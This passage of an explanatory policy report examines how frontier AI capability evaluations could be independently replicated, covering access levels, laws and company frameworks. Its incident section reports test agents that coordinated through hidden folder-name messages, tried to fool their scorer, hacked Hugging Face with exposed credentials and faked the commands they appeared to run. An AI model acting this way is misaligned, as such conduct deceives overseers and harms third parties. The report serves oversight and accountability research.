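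| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates | OpenAI | No fee, but about $400,000 in free computing credits | About 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

METR had more freedom to publish in the pilot than in the Hugging Face work. The four companies had no editorial control over the public report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's summary.

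METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*, though companies have given it access and tokens. Refusing fees removes one reason to go easy on a company, but METR still depends on companies for future access. Wijk and colleagues say that some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction were affected by not wanting to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. UK AISI doesn't need developers' money either, but it also relies on them for early access.

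Contractors hired by the developer can often see more than other outsiders. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings and assist its lawyers. That probably made OpenAI's account more accurate, but a contractor's work isn't an independent replication when the client sets the questions and decides what to publish.

Rival developers are well placed to replicate a result because they have skilled engineers and plenty of computing power, and don't need a fee. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each had a commercial reason to find faults, which makes a favourable result more convincing and an unfavourable one less so. But developers who test each other's models may also soften their criticism, because each knows the other will be reporting on its models too. A developer will probably also be reluctant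 to show a competitor its unreleased checkpoints or training methods.

In a direct replication, the developer has already chosen the tasks, so the replicators' independence depends on running the model themselves, keeping the records and being free to publish any disagreement with the developer.

### The access a second team needs

For a direct replication, the developer must keep the tested checkpoint, including any helpful-only version, available after newer versions replace it. Safeguards can hinder even people who are only reading records. OpenAI's cyber classifiers interfered with Wijk and colleagues' analysis until the company let them use GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers.

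The model's recorded reasoning helps a team tell whether the model can't do a task or is refusing or holding back. The team also needs the test items, the harness, the sampling settings and enough time to run everything. Even with a generous deadline, a low usage limit can keep the team from finishing. For the Hugging Face work, OpenAI raised the limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

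*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It defines three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below. The table shows the items most relevant to replication.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
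| Model | Queries before release, checkpoints, helpful-only version, reasoning, option to switch off safety classifiers | Fine-tuning, control of sampling, log-probabilities | Internal activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Sampling settings, non-public tool configurations | Design of the software around the agent |
| Developer's own evaluations | Assertions about results and elicitation | Detailed description of methods | Full reports and transcripts |
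| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Log-probabilities show the probability a model assigns to each possible next token, and they can save a lot of repetition. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 30% of the time. Asking the question 100 times gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, whereas a team with log-probabilities can read the 30% directly, at least when the answer is a single token.

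Activations are the signals inside the model, and gradients show how its output would change if someone adjusted its weights. Charnock and colleagues argue that access to both produces the most accurate assessments, because it can reveal abilities that don't appear in the model's answers. The evidence comes from open models, and Charnock and colleagues found no case in which outside evaluators had tried these methods on a closed one.

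The levels seem designed for outsiders who bring their own tests, and they don't fit direct replication well. A team rerunning a developer's evaluation needs the kinds of model access in AL1, the sampling settings from AL2, and the full reports and transcripts from AL3, but not gradients. It also needs the test questions and the harness code, which none of the levels lists. Charnock and colleagues say developers can mix levels, so a company could offer this combination, which would probably reveal less about how it builds its models than AL3 access would.

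Charnock and colleagues think developers could clearly provide AL2 access today, but evaluators have often reported getting less than even AL1. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AL1 calls for 20 business days. In another case, OpenAI only assured METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That kind of assurance meets the AL1 standard for information, but METR couldn't check it.

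The comparison relies on public information up to January 2026, so it may miss private arrangements. METR's pilot began the following month and gave METR access to internal models, their reasoning and non-public evidence. The Hugging Face investigators received full transcripts, which would normally come with AL3, but they couldn't query the main model, which even AL1 would allow.

### Leaks and accidents

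Wider access could spread hazardous knowledge. Transcripts of a biology test may discuss particular pathogens, and prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to attackers. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two attempts by outsiders to break into its systems that year, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but evaluators with more access would be more attractive targets.

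Charnock and colleagues reply that a developer can give evaluators access to a model without giving them a copy. Evaluators can send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers, or they can work on the developer's premises. The developer can log which files they open, show them only what they need and give them accounts that expire automatically. Other industries use similar controls. Charnock and colleagues add that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, so the benefits of expanding access may outweigh the drawbacks. This argument is weak because companies have volunteered to give only limited access, which is little evidence of what they would gain by giving more.

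The controls are a better answer, but they make evaluators more dependent on the developer. The Hugging Face investigators began their draft on OpenAI's premises and couldn't edit it elsewhere until OpenAI sent it to them. They also used OpenAI's model to analyse the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to embed evaluators inside their companies, and those evaluators may face the same difficulty. For the most hazardous biology tests, this dependence is probably acceptable as long as the evaluators can publish their conclusion without the developer's approval, even if the details stay secret.

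A dangerous model can also cause harm during testing, so the risk of an accident grows with the number of teams running it. If each team had a 2% chance of letting an agent escape (an invented figure), the chance of at least one escape among five teams working separately would be almost 10%. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests, and it temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. UK AISI also had an incident that July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

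The attack on Hugging Face started in OpenAI's own test environment, so keeping outsiders away would not have prevented it. METR reports that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. An extra team may still add risk, but reducing the number of risky runs would be more effective than excluding outsiders. Outsiders can rescore existing transcripts, and several teams can take turns in one closely guarded environment instead of each building their own. However, a fault in the shared environment would affect every team's results, as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy network affected every run. For cyber tests that could damage real systems, containment probably matters more than avoiding shared faults.

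### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. They all installed software through the same service, Artifactory, and agents with impossible tasks found that they could leave each other messages in its folder names.

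Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without exploiting anything. They could have submitted these flags, but they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents therefore started looking for ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

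Nobody can realistically repeat this event. An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted it. Even with that model, the agents would need the same flaws in Artifactory and Hugging Face and the same exposed credentials. OpenAI has worked with the maker of Artifactory on patches, and Hugging Face has replaced at least some of the credentials.

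The investigators therefore relied on the agents' transcripts, which included their raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers.

Some of their most useful work was checking whether the records were complete. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of 100 messages from the board, 15 concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. With so small a sample, the transcripts could have covered anywhere from about 7% to 45% of the attack messages, so OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

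OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and probably identified the agent behind another six. The team concluded that it had transcripts from nearly all the relevant agents, though many had small gaps.

From the fuller records, the investigators learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, not a stage of a project as they had thought. They also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. Their first search for deception had missed these. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out having missed better ones.

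The three investigators had six days and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These analysis agents left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One write-up did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it gave a malicious code change an innocent description. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but they aren't confident they would have caught any. Another team could test for this by giving a sample of the transcripts to a different company's model and having people examine where the two models disagree.

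### Several accounts of one event

OpenAI, METR and Redwood all published accounts of the incident, but these aren't three independent findings. METR and Redwood investigated together, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their work. OpenAI supplied the transcripts and says the investigation informed its own analysis. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. Any flaw in the transcripts could easily have misled both teams.

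The best evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible comes from a comparison with Hugging Face's records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored online. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to an intruder. During its investigation, it had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. This description of the match comes from OpenAI, but the two companies started from different records, and Hugging Face could have objected publicly if it was wrong.

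There is less independent evidence about why the agents did it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues later concluded from the agents' reasoning that most wanted to understand the scorer. OpenAI's report, published the same day as theirs, describes agents that thought Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks. These accounts are compatible because different agents gave different reasons, and Greenblatt lists searching for solutions among the less common ones.

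An outsider can't easily check how common each motive was. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for including almost none. The reports also differ on smaller facts. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI describes one that found 14 that day. They may have counted differently, and a shared list would probably resolve the discrepancy.

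Accounts of this one event, however many there are, cannot show how often something similar would happen. Finding out would require new experiments in a secure environment, perhaps with other models and a harmless target. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of that kind could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

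Some readers wanted a more independent investigation. One, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, called for access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States. The comparison is good because crash investigators can't repeat the crash either, so they need the power to obtain all the records and publish what they find.

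### Substitutes for a rerun

When nobody can rerun an evaluation, a complete report at least tells readers what the developer did. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Under STREAM, a developer states:

- what threat the test is relevant to, and which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out
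- the number and type of questions, with an example, and how people or models graded the answers
- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the elicitation methods
- the average or highest score, its uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions
- how people performed on the same test, or why a human comparison wasn't suitable
- what evidence would have overturned the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements

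If some details are too hazardous to publish, the developer shows them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement in the report.

These details can prevent misleading comparisons. In its report on o3, for example, OpenAI used a version of the biology benchmark ProtocolQA that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who knew only the benchmark's name might have compared o3's score with results from the easier version.

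STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the test. The invented developer whose harness stopped every attempt after ten minutes instead of an hour could honestly complete every item on STREAM's list and still publish a score that was too low. The first version of STREAM also focuses on benchmarks rather than expert red-teaming or uplift trials.

Reanalysing the transcripts would probably reveal the ten-minute fault, because every unfinished attempt would end at the same point. It can also reveal refusals, cheating and correct answers that the scorer rejected, but not what the model would have done with better prompts. Reanalysis can fail if the developer supplies an unrepresentative selection, as OpenAI initially did when it chose transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. To avoid this, a developer could give evaluators a list of every run and let them choose a random sample.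 The evaluators could check for missing runs by comparing the list with a record kept for another purpose, such as bills for computing.

Comparing different methods can catch errors that a single analysis would miss. Wijk and colleagues estimated how much was missing from their transcripts in two ways. They traced messages to find gaps, and they calculated how much activity was erased when the agents' computers sometimes reset. The resets had removed 3–4% of activity, which was consistent with the gaps. But both estimates used the same transcripts and AI analysts, so a fault in the transcripts or the analysts could have affected both estimates. Capability evaluations that share a token limit have the same weakness.

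If none of these checks is good enough, the developer can make a narrower claim. The invented developer could say that one checkpoint solved 12 of 40 tasks with a particular harness and ten attempts at each, rather than that its model can't break into company networks. Wijk and colleagues limit their claims in this way. They say only that they saw no evidence that the agents had managed to erase earlier entries from their transcripts by 13 July, the end of the period they investigated. The date matters because agents later gained further access to OpenAI's systems.

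Narrowing a claim doesn't correct errors in the evidence. If the developer says that each attempt could last up to an hour, but a fault ended attempts after ten minutes, even the narrower claim is false. Readers may also forget the qualifications and treat "solved 12 of 40 tasks" as proof that the model is safe. And the developer still has to decide whether to release the model. If its claim covers only those 40 tasks, it should assume that the model may have the dangerous capability when choosing safeguards.

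## What do laws and company policies require?

None of the laws, codes and company policies below requires an outside group to replicate a developer's dangerous-capability result before release. The European Union (EU) comes closest. Developers that sign its code of practice agree to have independent evaluators test many of their new models before release, but the evaluators don't have to repeat the developer's own tests. California and New York mainly require developers to publish what they did, and company policies leave most decisions about outside checks to the company.

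### The EU's law and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The developer must evaluate such a model using standardised, up-to-date protocols and document its attempts to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer's own staff can do all of this.

A voluntary code describes in more detail how to comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

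The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (Appendix 3). Its glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions, so that other researchers can check them. Direct replication tests something close to this ability.

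The code requires only that others could repeat an evaluation. Samwald and colleagues list several ways to show this, including a successful reproduction by an independent third party. A developer can instead give its data, code and documentation securely to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, or rely on public tools and technical standards. A developer could therefore meet the requirement without anyone rerunning the test.

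Handing over the materials is still useful because it would give the AI Office most of what a second team needs. The main thing missing would be the model. Signatories must keep descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years, but that duty doesn't explicitly include the checkpoint they tested.

Other parts of Appendix 3 deal with errors that make a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs that lower scores. The code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations.

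Appendix 3 requires testing by independent external evaluators as well as by the developer. The external evaluators can use their own tasks, so their work will usually be an indirect replication at best.

Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. This definition is stricter than much current practice, but it leaves some cases unclear. A consultancy that earns most of its income from one AI company presumably would not qualify. METR's reliance on companies for access could also be considered operational dependence.

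The external evaluation must take place before the developer puts the model on the EU market. Developers often use a model internally for months before that. During this period, the code requires continuous risk assessment but allows "lighter-touch" evaluations that don't have to meet Appendix 3. This gap is serious for claims about automated AI research, because they matter as soon as internal use begins.

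### When a developer can skip external evaluation

The code has two exemptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

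To qualify for the exemption, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

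This exemption makes sense for a smaller model released after a flagship. But if the evaluators underestimated the flagship's capabilities, a developer could release several weaker models that are still dangerous without any outside evaluation.

The allowance for small gains could also exempt a large gain that builds up over several models. An exempt model still goes through the developer's own full assessment, so it seems it could later serve as a reference model. A developer could then compare each new model with the previous exempt one. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare every new model with one that outsiders had tested.

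If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the assessments it skipped. That is a long time if the model lost its status because it proved dangerous, though the developer would still have to address any risk it knew to be unacceptable.

The second exemption applies when a developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer must start the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. When it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, it must then account for the uncertainty caused by the lack of external evaluation.

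Samwald and colleagues don't specify how much to allow for this uncertainty. In the earlier worked example, a second negative result cut the remaining risk from 7.0% to 4.2%, so a developer that found no evaluator should base its safeguards on the higher figure. The exemption may matter a great deal because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer can also deter evaluators by offering too little time or demanding strict confidentiality, so the AI Office should examine the terms offered in any failed search.

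### The Commission's own evaluations

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the Commission's powers as including recalls, access to models and requests for information. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the information it has from the developer isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

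Article 92 of the EU AI Act is probably the strongest legal basis for a replication that the developer hasn't agreed to. The AI Office could ask for a developer's harness and tasks, rerun the evaluation, and then try better elicitation. But Article 92 doesn't oblige the Office to check every release, so developers don't have to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model. The Office would also need skilled staff or contractors, and would have to compete for the same few specialists as everyone else.

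According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe are exempt. Signatories agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Researchers could use this access to replicate a published result, but not in time to affect the original release.

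### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Legislators removed an audit requirement from an earlier draft.

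The state's attorney general enforces the law. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A specific promise of outside replication would therefore create a legal risk that a vague one would not. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A failed replication would rarely be enough to show that a developer had broken this rule, but a developer that ignored the failure and repeated its original claim might be breaking it.

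New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the procedure. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's and seem to have removed this requirement. It would have added little work for developers, who need most of those records themselves, and it would have made later replications much easier. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and $3 million for later ones.

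Illinois's SB 315 goes further and provides for annual audits, starting in 2028. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised or drew a conclusion its records don't support. But an audit doesn't necessarily involve running the model again. A yearly audit may also come too late, since Anthropic would release about ten frontier models between audits at its recent pace.

The 2025 text of SB 813, another California bill, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and developers with a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits over harm. This could encourage replication if certifiers had to rerun the decisive tests. If they only had to read documents, a developer could gain legal protection based on a result that nobody else had reproduced. Developers might also look for the most lenient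 certifier.

The 2025 text of AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but it doesn't require developers to commission audits. It would mainly help by making auditors more trustworthy where another law or a contract requires an audit.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

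An external auditor could improve on current practice, especially at companies that have never had one. The accord would do more for replication if the companies let the auditor choose a few results each year for an outside team to rerun.

In an essay published earlier that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing third-party evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this whether or not other companies did. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment.

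Embedded evaluators could solve several problems that outside teams face. They could see checkpoints months before release, obtain the original harness, and check claims about automated AI research before a model was widely used inside the company. But both pledges cover only access, so the companies could honour them without anyone replicating a result, and no outside body enforces them. Their value will depend on whether the evaluators can choose which results to rerun and publish a disagreement without the company's approval.

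### Company frameworks

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve of the 20 companies that had promised to publish a safety framework have done so. Anthropic claims some credit for this in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the unconditional pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic justified the rewrite mainly as a response to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what every developer does. Without the unconditional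 pause, replication is somewhat less useful, since a second team's finding matters most when the developer has said in advance how it would respond.

However, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy provides for outside experts to review the company's risk reports in certain circumstances. They would examine its evidence and reasoning, which is a broader check than an audit of procedures but does not require new evaluation runs. Anthropic has since revised the policy to at least version 3.3.

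OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves more to the company's discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI would have third parties evaluate its safeguards if it judged this necessary and high-quality testing was available. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this wording may change.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is even weaker on this point. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, outside input on safeguards was optional and advisory. The company had also replaced a fixed schedule for evaluations with a promise to conduct them regularly.

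The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that several companies had published fuller frameworks as EU and US compliance deadlines approached. It credited Anthropic for committing to third-party audits but concluded that company frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

Companies can also keep their legal obligations and their more ambitious promises in separate documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. If only the framework counts under California's law, the attorney general may be unable to penalise Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

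### How the frameworks score on replication

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI rated all twelve frameworks in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher scored three of the four areas, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency.

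One criterion concerns third-party replication of capability evaluations. The table compares it with the overall score and the score for involving external auditors.

| Company | Overall | Third-party replication | External auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 24% | 0% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 10% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
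| Microsoft | 18% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 0% | 25% |

The median score for replication is 10%. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, shows how far apart auditing and replication can be. It promised annual external audits but made no commitment on replication. (SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.)

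Even these low scores may be too high. A company could earn full marks by outsourcing its evaluations to a third party, even if no one reproduced the results. Anthropic received the highest score for promising to publish evaluation materials and consult outside experts, although Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it did not commit to having third parties reproduce or audit its results. The score applies to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced.

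Every company scored 0% on a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports without interference. This may be the more important finding for independent replication, because a second team must be able to publish results that disagree with the developer's.

Multiplying the study's weights shows that the replication criterion makes up only 0.75% of a company's overall score, so the overall score is a poor measure of the company's commitment to replication.

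All the study's scores are based on what companies have written, so they can underrate a company that does more than it promises and overrate one that breaks its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. The scores also reflect whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. They involve judgement too. The study rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, another rating project that used a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Readers can check the study's judgements because Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning and supporting quotations for all 780 scores.

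### The requirements compared

In this table, "disclosure" means that the developer must publish or report information, and "evaluation" means that someone must test the model.

| Instrument | What it requires | Before release? | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation, which the developer can do itself | Yes, under the code | European Commission |
| EU code, safety chapter | Repeatable evaluations and independent external evaluation, with two exemptions | Yes | European Commission, through the Act |
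| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Access for the Commission's own evaluation, if it decides to conduct one | Not routinely | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure, including any use of outside evaluators | By the time of release | State attorney general |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Optional certification by private bodies | Developer's choice | Attorney general designates the certifiers |
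| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | Enrolment of auditors, but no audits | No | State agency |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | By the time of release | State attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 | Not tied to each release | State authorities |
| White House accord | External auditor, internal controls and a board committee | No known release condition | Nobody, legally |
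| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Access for embedded evaluators | Possible, since they would work inside the company | Nobody outside the companies |
| Anthropic's policy | Outside review of risk reports in some circumstances | Not for every release | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework | Third-party testing when OpenAI judges it necessary | At OpenAI's discretion | Mainly OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Optional outside input | At the company's discretion | Mainly Google DeepMind |
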